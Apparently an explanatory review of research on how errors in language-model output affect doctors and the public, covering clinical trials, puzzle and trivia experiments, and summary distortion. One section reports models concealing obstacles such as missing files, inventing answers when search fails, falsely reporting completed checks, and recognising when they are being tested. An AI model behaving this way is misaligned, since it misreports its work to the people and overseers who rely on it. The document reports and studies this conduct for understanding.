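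By the end of the long runs, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the other models did worse. Giving the models tools did not help, while longer documents and irrelevant files in the same folder increased the damage. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released stronger models since, so their newest ones may corrupt less than 25%.

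Laban and colleagues found that the errors were sparse but severe. Most edits would pass inspection, and then a single one would do serious damage that later edits preserved. If damage of 25% had been spread evenly over 20 edits, each edit would have damaged about 1.4% of the remaining content, and a person who looked at every version might have noticed a steady decline. Spot checks are poorly suited to finding sparse errors, but comparing the final document with the original would reveal the loss if somebody had kept the original and knew which changes were intentional.

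Many systems now divide a task among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. If the agent that extracts the methotrexate dose passes on "15 mg", the agents that compare the dose with a guideline and write the letter have no evidence against it unless they can open the record themselves.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 configurations of agents. By its measure, agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and agents with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These multiples are hard to translate into failed tasks, since a failure rate above 6% cannot rise seventeenfold, but the difference suggests that a check between agents stops many errors from spreading.

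The effect of dividing the work among several agents depended on the task. Central coordination improved performance by 81% on financial analysis, which splits naturally into parallel parts. On tasks where each step depended on the last, every arrangement with several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A referral summary looks more like these sequential tasks, because the letter depends on the comparison and the comparison depends on the extracted dose.

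### Obstacles that the model does not report

Sometimes the trouble starts outside the model. A file is missing or a search tool fails, and the model carries on and delivers something that looks complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a section to this, under the heading "Blocker Deception". In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company acknowledges that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles than GPT-6 Astra did. 极客公园 gives the rates from the system card:

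| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model conceals an obstacle such as a missing file | 11% | 22% | 24% |
| Model makes up an answer when its search tool is broken | 8% | 23% | – |

These figures reverse part of an earlier improvement. OpenAI had reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a broken-search test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and made misleading statements about its coding work, such as false reports of completed checks, four times as often. OpenAI has since changed some of its alignment tests, so multiplying the figures from the two cards together would not give a reliable comparison.

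In the search test, as OpenAI described it for GPT-6 Astra, a model fails if its final message does not acknowledge that search was unavailable. A model could therefore fail even with a correct answer recalled from training. The reader would still believe that the model had looked the matter up that day, when an answer recalled from training could miss a drug warning issued last month.

Suppose the family doctor asks a model to check the methotrexate patient's recent blood tests before drafting the referral, but the results file does not open. If the draft says "blood tests reviewed, no concerns", the model has hallucinated. Leaving blood tests out of the draft is effectively an omission, which is harder to spot. The specialist knows that somebody ordered the check, so they may assume the results were normal and lower their estimate of the patient's risk of liver damage, even though the model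 never read the results.

OpenAI ran the GPT-6 Astra versions of these tests without the standard instructions its own products include to discourage such behaviour. For GPT-6.2, the company reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The search figures in the table come from using the model directly through OpenAI's programming interface, as a hospital or software supplier normally would when building its own system. These organisations would need to know about the problem before they could write their own instructions to address it.

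The behaviour also occurs outside tests. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

### Tests without a reader

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to 极客公园, GPT-6.2 Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 85% of test runs. Partly for this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it expects a grader, the true rate at which it fails to report them in a busy clinic would be higher than 22%. The tests cannot show whether this is so, and OpenAI's habit of choosing difficult cases would tend to make the true rate lower.

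These tests also didn't have anyone read the output and make a decision based on it. A marker gives the same penalty to an invented disease that any doctor would reject and to a plausible wrong dose. Suppose that one referral in 50 has an attachment that does not open, and that the model conceals the problem 22% of the time. In 10,000 referrals, 44 drafts would hide a missing document. Some specialists would notice that the blood tests were missing and telephone the practice, and others would prescribe without them. The number of changed prescriptions could be anywhere from none to 44, and finding it requires testing how doctors respond to wrong output.

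## Trials in which doctors received wrong advice from a model

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and colleagues studied how doctors respond to wrong model output by deliberately including it in a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. They posted the results that year as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and the journal NEJM AI published the trial in 2026.

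### Deliberate errors in three of six cases

Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors to two groups of 22. All had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. One group received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

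Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The overall score and the top-diagnosis score largely measure the same thing, because in MedPath's marking scheme the best top diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative 9, while each of the other items earned at most one. The first registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), had planned only two points for the best top diagnosis. This change is a reason for caution about the overall score, but the top-diagnosis result does not depend on its weight. Because a reasonable alternative earned half marks, 76.1% is not exactly the share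 of doctors' top diagnoses that were right, but it is probably close, since the spread of the scores implies that markers seldom gave half marks.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups received the same advice. If the inserted errors did not lower scores on those three, the loss on the altered cases was twice the average, or about 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, their loss on the top diagnosis was about 52 points. By this estimate, roughly half of the doctors who read a wrong recommendation missed a diagnosis that they would have got right with the unaltered advice. The estimate is crude because a doctor who spotted one error may have distrusted the correct advice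 too, in which case some of the loss came from the unaltered cases.

The intervals in the table reflect how much doctors vary, but the trial also sampled errors, and only a handful of them. Three different mistakes, more obvious or better hidden, could have produced quite another result. Nor can the trial show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. (The group has since tested warning cues, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

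Both groups had a model, so the difference between them measures how much worse doctors do when partly wrong advice replaces ordinary advice. Finding out whether a hospital's doctors would be better off without a model would require some doctors to work unaided.

An older study by Jabbour and colleagues did include an unaided baseline, though it tested a system that interprets medical images, not a language model. Systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below that baseline, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the system also displayed an explanation, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. So wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be without the system.

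Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

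### The comparison with a colleague

In a reply to the Qazi trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. They think the right response to such errors depends on how accurate the doctor is compared with the model, and on whether the two make different mistakes.

The trial cannot show that doctors deferred to a machine more than they would have deferred to a person, because no group received the same errors under a colleague's name. Automation bias, the term in the trial's title, is one possible explanation for the over-reliance it measured, and ordinary respect for a second opinion is another. The difference hardly matters to the patient, but it may matter to a health system, because a mistaken colleague misleads the few doctors who ask, while a widely used model can give the same wrong answer in every clinic that asks the same question.

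If a model is right more often than a doctor, and the doctor cannot tell which of them is right in a particular case, the doctor will make fewer mistakes by following the model. Some of the remaining mistakes will look like gullibility. The doctors in the Qazi trial had trained with and used a model that is usually right about cases like these, and they could not have known that the researchers had raised its error rate to at least 50%. If each inserted error concerned the top diagnosis, a doctor who followed every recommendation would have got at most half of the top diagnoses right, but the group got about three-quarters right. The doctors evidently did not accept every recommendation, although some of the right answers came from doctors who never consulted the model.

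So the trial only partly answers the reply. It shows that trained doctors do not reliably catch errors they should catch. Whether they would do better to ignore the model depends on how much its unaltered advice helps them.

### Trials of unaltered advice

The first well-known trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve diagnosis, even though the model alone scored higher than either group. This suggests under-reliance more than over-reliance.

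A later trial of management decisions, published in *Nature Medicine*, was more favourable. NEJM Clinician reports that 92 doctors, 25 of them still in specialist training, worked through five complex cases based on real patients, and that those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it. The doctors with GPT-4 also took longer, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

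An earlier trial by Qazi's group, unlike the later one, included a group of doctors who had no model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan completed the study after AI training, and those with a model scored far higher than those without. The doctors without a model scored low, which left plenty of room for improvement. The table compares that trial with two from 2026 that also report percentage scores.

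| Trial | Doctors | Without a model | With a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Pakistani trial | 58 | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 46 | 71% | 83% | about 87% |

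Everett and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and comment on both. Doctors who saw the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. Those who gave their own analysis first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's. Part of that improvement may come from looking at the case a second time, but this cannot explain the higher score of the doctors who saw the model's analysis first.

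The average also hides some harm. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a doctor would act on, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The rises totalled 102 points and the falls 13, so the rises were also larger on average.

Chanda and colleagues measured the harm more directly by comparing doctors' answers before and after they saw a model's advice. Their 46 doctors, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They answered alone first, then could change each answer after seeing the one given by a system called CORA, along with the textbook and guideline passages it had retrieved. The researchers did not alter CORA's answers. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Wrong advice accounts for 17 of those 23 changes. In the other six, the doctor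 abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with. No control group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the corrections might have happened anyway.

The largest of these trials, reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), tested a newer model, GPT-5.4. In it, 101 American generalists wrote management plans for cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor completed two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still worse than those of many AI systems alone. The chat transcripts help explain this gap. Doctors who used the model exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suitable suggestion, their plans would have scored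 higher than both their original plans and the model's.

That last finding needs some care, because doctors in a clinic don't know in advance which suggestions are suitable. Wu and colleagues also tested the AI systems alone, and more than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Adopting everything on the model's list does not protect a doctor from those errors. The true share may be lower, because the automatic marking was strict about actions that a plan implied but did not state.

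In these trials of unaltered advice, the model's advice usually helped more than it harmed, with the 2024 trial as the main exception. This agrees with a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which doctors with a model did better on average than doctors alone. *AI Consilium* adds that the benefit varied widely and that the risk of publication bias was substantial. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the gain.

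### Shared and separate mistakes

A model can correct a doctor only on cases where the doctor is wrong and the model is right. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, therefore want hospitals to measure how far the two sets of errors overlap before they adopt a model. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 845 | 60 |
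| **Doctor wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The doctor alone makes 95 errors and the model alone makes 75. A doctor who always followed the model would make 75 too, while one who somehow always knew which of them was right would make only 15. Where real doctors end up depends on how often they accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice:

> errors removed = (share of good advice accepted × 80) − (share of bad advice accepted × 60)

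In the skin study, doctors who had been wrong when CORA was right switched to its answer 64% of the time, and doctors who had been right when CORA was wrong gave up their answer 35% of the time. At those rates, the doctors in the example would correct 51 errors and introduce 21, leaving 65, which is fewer than either the doctors or the model would make alone. If they accepted all of the model's advice, they would make its 75 errors, however much those overlapped with their own. Doctors therefore benefit from the difference between their mistakes and the model's only if they have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

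Chanda and colleagues found that this ability depended heavily on whether a doctor thought that the passages CORA cited supported its answer:

| | Accepted good advice | Accepted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| No citation seemed supportive | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

In the example with 1,000 cases, either pattern would remove a net total of about 22 errors, so average accuracy would not distinguish them. But the trusting doctors in the first row would introduce 39 new errors, and the wary doctors in the second row only five. The doctors did better overall than either row implies because citations seemed supportive more often when CORA was right.

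The 65% figure is based on 23 decisions. Doctors also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. A trial that assigned good and bad citations at random could test whether the citations themselves affected doctors' decisions.

The same study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the doctor had also been wrong in 44 of those. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27. They were therefore wrong together about 1.6 times as often as expected by chance, presumably because some questions were hard for anyone. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital could reject a model when this ratio exceeds 1.2. CORA would fail that test, yet the doctors' accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. A high ratio is a reasonable warning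 against treating a model as an independent check, but by itself it seems a poor reason to reject a model that helps.

A model's diagnoses can also overlap more with a doctor's when the model sees the doctor's opinion. Everett and colleagues examined a random sample of 58 cases. When the model answered first, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases. When the doctor answered first and the model could see the answer, the figure was 48%. A doctor might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

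### How much wrong advice would cancel the benefit

Half of the cases in the error group of the Qazi trial came with wrong advice, which is far more than the models in these trials produced unaided. The results can still give a rough idea of how bad a model would have to be before doctors were better off without it. If every extra wrong recommendation costs a fixed number of points, the benefit disappears when

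> share of extra wrong advice = gain from ordinary advice / loss per wrong recommendation

In the Qazi trial, the loss was about 28 points per altered case. The American doctors in the Everett trial gained 6.8 or 9.9 points from ordinary advice, depending on who answered first, so at that rate of loss they would do no better than without the model if 24% or 35% of cases were altered. The doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial gained 27.5 points, so their break-even share would be 98%. The trials used different marking schemes and different doctors, so these figures are not a sound basis for a safety limit. But the contrast illustrates the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu numerically. The same share of wrong advice that would leave a strong doctor worse off than having no model could still leave a doctor with a weak starting point better off.

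The loss per error could be higher in a clinic than in the trial, because doctors who rarely meet an error may check less, as people did in the monitoring experiments, and many doctors have less than 75 minutes for six cases. The loss could also be lower, because a real patient can contradict a wrong summary and a test result may expose the mistake before treatment starts. Neither can happen with written cases, which most randomised trials have used, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In that study, a model made suggestions while doctors were still asking questions, but the consultations were simulated.

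Marks are also a poor measure of harm. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the model alone scored higher on average than the doctors who used it, but the doctors did better in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved red flags (signs of possible serious disease) and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor who follows the model may gain a few marks on each of ten ordinary cases but miss a red flag in another. The doctor's total score could still rise, even if the missed red flag put a patient in intensive care.

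## Experiments in which the public received wrong or distorted output

Doctors can check a model's advice against their training, but most people who ask a chatbot for help know little about the subject. Researchers have used puzzles, film trivia, shopping and a choice of medicine to study how the public handles wrong output.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

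A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared next to the puzzles, and people could choose to consult it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

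The 80% figure overstates the damage, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, but it includes people who never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. On that assumption, of every 80 wrong answers that people followed, roughly 27 replaced a right answer, and on the other 53 puzzles they would have been wrong without the chatbot. The broad definition of over-reliance counts all 80, though the narrow one counts only the 27.

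If the people who opened the chatbot were as good at puzzles as everyone else, wrong output made them miss almost 60% of the puzzles they would otherwise have answered correctly. The rough estimate for the doctors in the Qazi trial is almost the same share. The similarity may be a coincidence, but there is no sign in these figures that expertise protected the doctors.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, and the rating did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and there was no clear difference between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. People's more confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be right.

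Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny. However, they recorded people's answers and did not measure scrutiny directly. Across the experiments, people followed the chatbot in 73% of the cases in which they consulted it and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, including any in which the person checked the explanation carefully and still found it convincing. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, which is consistent with surrender. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, but that could be because they were better at spotting the mistakes.

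### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right with the chatbot (half its answers wrong) | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Puzzles on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
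| Wrong answers followed, when people opened it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Time pressure made people slightly less likely to open the chatbot and barely changed how often they followed its wrong answers, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to increase reliance. It had a clearer effect on what people did after rejecting a wrong answer. In the combined data, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one in only 6% of cases and with another wrong one in 14%. A doctor who correctly distrusts a summary at the end of a busy clinic may likewise have no time to check the record.

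In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. The share of the system's wrong answers they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, though they still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

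The experiment combined pay and feedback, so their effects can't be separated. Feedback would be harder to provide in most workplaces. A specialist who prescribes the wrong dose may not find out until the next blood test, and may never connect the result with a sentence in a summary.

### When access to the chatbot helps

Suppose the chatbot is right with probability p. With the rounded figures from the first experiment, the gains and losses cancel out when

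> 25p = 15(1 − p), which gives p = 15/40 = 37.5%

Access to the chatbot therefore helps on average if the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. In the experiment it was right only half the time, which was still enough to help overall. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it.

The same calculation gives different results for the two groups in the third experiment:

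| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The first row gives 36% because it uses unrounded figures. People who received pay and feedback solved many more puzzles alone, so correct output could help them less and wrong output could harm them more. A chatbot that was right half the time did not help them. The break-even points for the third experiment are imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Considering that uncertainty alone, the break-even point could be anywhere from 14% to 48% without pay and feedback, and from 34% to 71% with them.

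Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that is statistically better than you may be the best policy. Their results support this for any competent chatbot. The best current models score about 97% on easy questions. At that accuracy, the figures from the first experiment imply a gain of about 24 points from access to the chatbot. All the break-even points in the table are far below 97%.

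The argument is weaker for the chatbot that people used. People in the third group solved 64% of the puzzles when they had a reason to try, so relying on a chatbot that was right half the time meant giving up accuracy to save effort. That is sensible for an unpaid puzzle but not for a prescription. The participants also had little basis for making this choice deliberately, because nobody had told them how often the chatbot was wrong.

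The break-even point also weights every answer equally. If introducing a mistake does ten times as much harm as correcting one does good, the equation becomes 25p = 150(1 − p), and the chatbot must be correct about 86% of the time. Like the treatment threshold, the break-even point depends on the harms as well as the probabilities.

Puzzles differ from most decisions in ways that could make people either more or less likely to accept wrong output. A puzzle contains everything a person needs to check the answer, whereas the specialist in the methotrexate case had no record to compare with the summary. Wrong output should therefore be easier to reject in the experiments than in a clinic. But the chatbot gave the wrong answers that people are already tempted to give, and less tempting errors might fool fewer people. The experiments also used only seven puzzles in one session, so they cannot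 show how people behave after months of use, when some may have lost trust in the system and others may have stopped checking its output.

### People stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people the option of not answering, a choice that Shaw and Nave had not measured. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text was unlikely to mention, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered almost every question wrongly.

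When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%. Confidence went the other way, from 30 out of 100 to 76 in the experiment that measured it. In the paid groups, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table averages the three experiments that measured accuracy:

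| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28 | 44 | 28 |
| AI, no money at stake | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| No AI, money at stake | 29 | 37 | 34 |
| AI, money at stake | 16 | 79 | 6 |

With no money at stake, AI added about 45 wrong answers per 100 questions. In net terms, about 18 of these replaced right answers and 27 replaced "I don't know". Measuring only the fall in accuracy would therefore miss more than half of the new errors. Grading models only as right or wrong has the same problem, because it doesn't distinguish a wrong guess from "I don't know".

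This matters for decision support because people often look for better information when they know they lack it. A specialist can telephone the practice if the current dose is unknown, but has no reason to call after reading "15 mg".

The effect also occurred when people had not chosen to ask for advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines, and unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of questions, down from 35%. Some designers of model-based search have tried colour-coded warnings to make readers doubt such answers when they have reason to.

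With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right, which suggests that incentives can work without the feedback that Shaw and Nave provided. But paid participants with AI still declined far fewer questions than those without it. At the experiments' rates, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over six questions, compared with 5 cents for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from searching the web.

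The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% does not estimate how current AI affects people's accuracy, because the design made the AI's answers almost always wrong, and no way of using it could have raised accuracy much. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, although all the ones the researchers checked failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives. No one has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with a model that is usually right. If they did, the loss would be smaller, because most of the answers that replaced "I don't know" would be right.

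### Summaries that changed the tone of a review

In an earlier version of their UC San Diego paper on model-written summaries, Alessa, Somane and colleagues assumed that reframing changes readers' decisions. After a peer reviewer objected that nobody had tested this on people, they added an experiment to the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025).

Seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries written by a language model, and said whether they would buy the products, which included headsets and radios. They said they would buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage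 points, a relative increase of about 62%.

Alessa and colleagues deliberately chose strong examples. They told the reviewer that the original reviews were neutral or negative and the model had turned them positive. In their earlier tests, only about 4% of summaries of Amazon reviews shifted from neutral or negative to positive. With most of the models, a shift from positive to neutral was more common, at 6% to 7%, and it occurred in 21% of one small model's summaries.

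If the strongly positive shifts raised purchases by 32 points and nothing else had any effect, model-written summaries would raise purchases by only about 1.3 points overall. The more common shifts towards neutral would probably lower purchases, so the net effect could be negative. A misleading summary still matters to an individual buyer, whatever the average effect.

The experiment also can't show that tone alone changed people's minds, because a summary that makes a negative review positive has usually left out complaints as well as changed the tone. In an example from Alessa and colleagues, a reviewer praises a tablet as fun, fast and light, but returns it because of its limited storage. GPT-3.5's summary keeps the complaints and some of the praise, but drops the remark that the tablet was enjoyable most of the time. The researchers' classifier rated the review neutral and the summary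 negative. To separate the effect of tone from the effects of content and length, an experiment would have to compare the distorted summaries with faithful ones of the same length.

Participants also spent no money. They said they would buy in 52% of cases after a neutral or negative review, which suggests that they said yes readily. A real shopper would also see a price, a star rating and other reviews, any of which could offset a misleading summary.

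### How often models reframe and hallucinate

On average across the models tested, 26% of summaries changed the sentiment of their source. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma, were all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer and larger models did not always do better. For news interviews, Alessa and colleagues reported changes in 42% of summaries from Gemma 3, the largest of the open models, compared with 22% to 26% for the four models in the original tests.

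Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the sentiment, and its ratings matched the reviewers' stars 92% of the time in a check on 500 Amazon reviews. Misclassified texts could therefore account for some of the apparent changes, especially for models that changed the sentiment of only about 15% of product reviews. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have reframed the same texts less.

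The paper also reports that models hallucinated on 60% of questions about news from after their training. The researchers showed models true and false versions of news items and asked whether each was true. In the results from the paper's earlier version, Llama-3-8B called 25% of the true items false, Llama-3.2-3B 65% and Phi-3-mini 91%. These figures average 60.33%, exactly the published rate, so the rate appears to measure how often these three models called true news false. Phi-3-mini also called 98% of the false items false, so it answered "false" to nearly everything. The rate is evidence that small models give answers about events that aren't in their training data, but it is a poor guide to how often a model invents facts when summarising a document.

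Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and every problem. Some reduced one distortion but increased another. For example, making negative words less likely reduced sentiment changes in Llama-3-8B's summaries of Amazon reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised the share of summaries that focused too heavily on the start of a review from 7.0% to 18.4%. For news, asking models to state their confidence with each verdict raised the share of pairs in which Phi-3-mini judged both the true and the false version correctly from 8% to 29%, but the larger Llama-3-8B's share fell slightly, from 21% to 19%.

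### An invented mechanism in a choice of medicine

*When Hallucinations Travel* describes two studies of how a false claim enters a person's reasoning. Participants read standard information about medicines, received an AI reply with hallucinations of varying severity, and then chose a medicine. The first study had 295 participants and the second had 242.

In the first study, stronger hallucinations changed how people understood a relationship between risks and how they weighed how quickly a medicine takes effect against how long it lasts. They also made people more likely to confuse the AI's claims with the original information, especially when the AI invented an explanation of why something happens.

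A false mechanism might be harder than a false number to keep separate from the standard information. In an invented example, the standard leaflet says that one medicine works faster and causes more stomach pain, and the AI adds that the medicine's rapid absorption irritates the stomach. The false claim connects the two true facts and makes them easier to remember, so a person who later recalls all three may think they came from the leaflet.

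The second study recorded people as they talked through their decisions. Those who received stronger hallucinations used more of the false material in their reasoning, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. When they later recalled the interaction, they were also worse at reasoning about where the claims came from. The effects on what people later passed on and how they reflected afterwards were more limited.

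These results do not by themselves show that people chose worse medicines, because a person can give a false reason for a choice they would have made anyway. They do suggest a problem with corrections, since telling a patient to disregard what the chatbot said works only if the patient remembers which parts came from the chatbot.

### Invented facts and reframing compared

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, wrong answers from a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 27 points among people who opened it. In another experiment, reframed summaries raised intended purchases by 32 points. These figures don't show whether invented facts or reframing has the stronger effect, because the experiments measured different things. The first also used errors that people were already inclined to make, while the second used the most distorted summaries.

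Invented facts are usually easier to check than misleading emphasis. A reviewer can compare "15 mg" with the record and see that it is wrong. If the summary gives the right dose but plays down the blood test, every fact matches the record, and the reviewer has to judge whether the emphasis is fair.

Reframing may also be harder to undo. In online experiments that did not involve AI, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026, *Learning From False Stories*) found that false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs after a correction, but false stories continued to influence them. This lasting influence disappeared when the researchers used more neutral stories, so the positive or negative tone seems to have mattered. However, these stories were false, and the effect of a misleading tone in a summary of true facts might not last as long.

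The medicine studies complicate this comparison between hallucination and reframing, because an invented mechanism is a factual error that can still shape a person's whole explanation. The effect of a false claim may depend more on how well it fits the rest of the story than on which type of error it is.

In a direct test, researchers would give each doctor one of three equally long summaries of the methotrexate patient's record: one faithful, one with the wrong dose and one that plays down the blood test. The researchers could compare the doses the doctors chose, then correct the summaries and let the doctors choose again.

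## What people do and say about trust after they meet errors

Most participants in the experiments above never learned which outputs were wrong, but people at work sometimes do. The specialist may learn from the next blood test that the methotrexate patient had been taking 10 mg, and may then stop trusting such summaries or carry on as before.

Research on this question is older than language models. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people abandoned a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than a person did. This reaction became known as algorithm aversion. Other researchers found circumstances in which people trusted algorithms too much, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

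### Trust over repeated decisions

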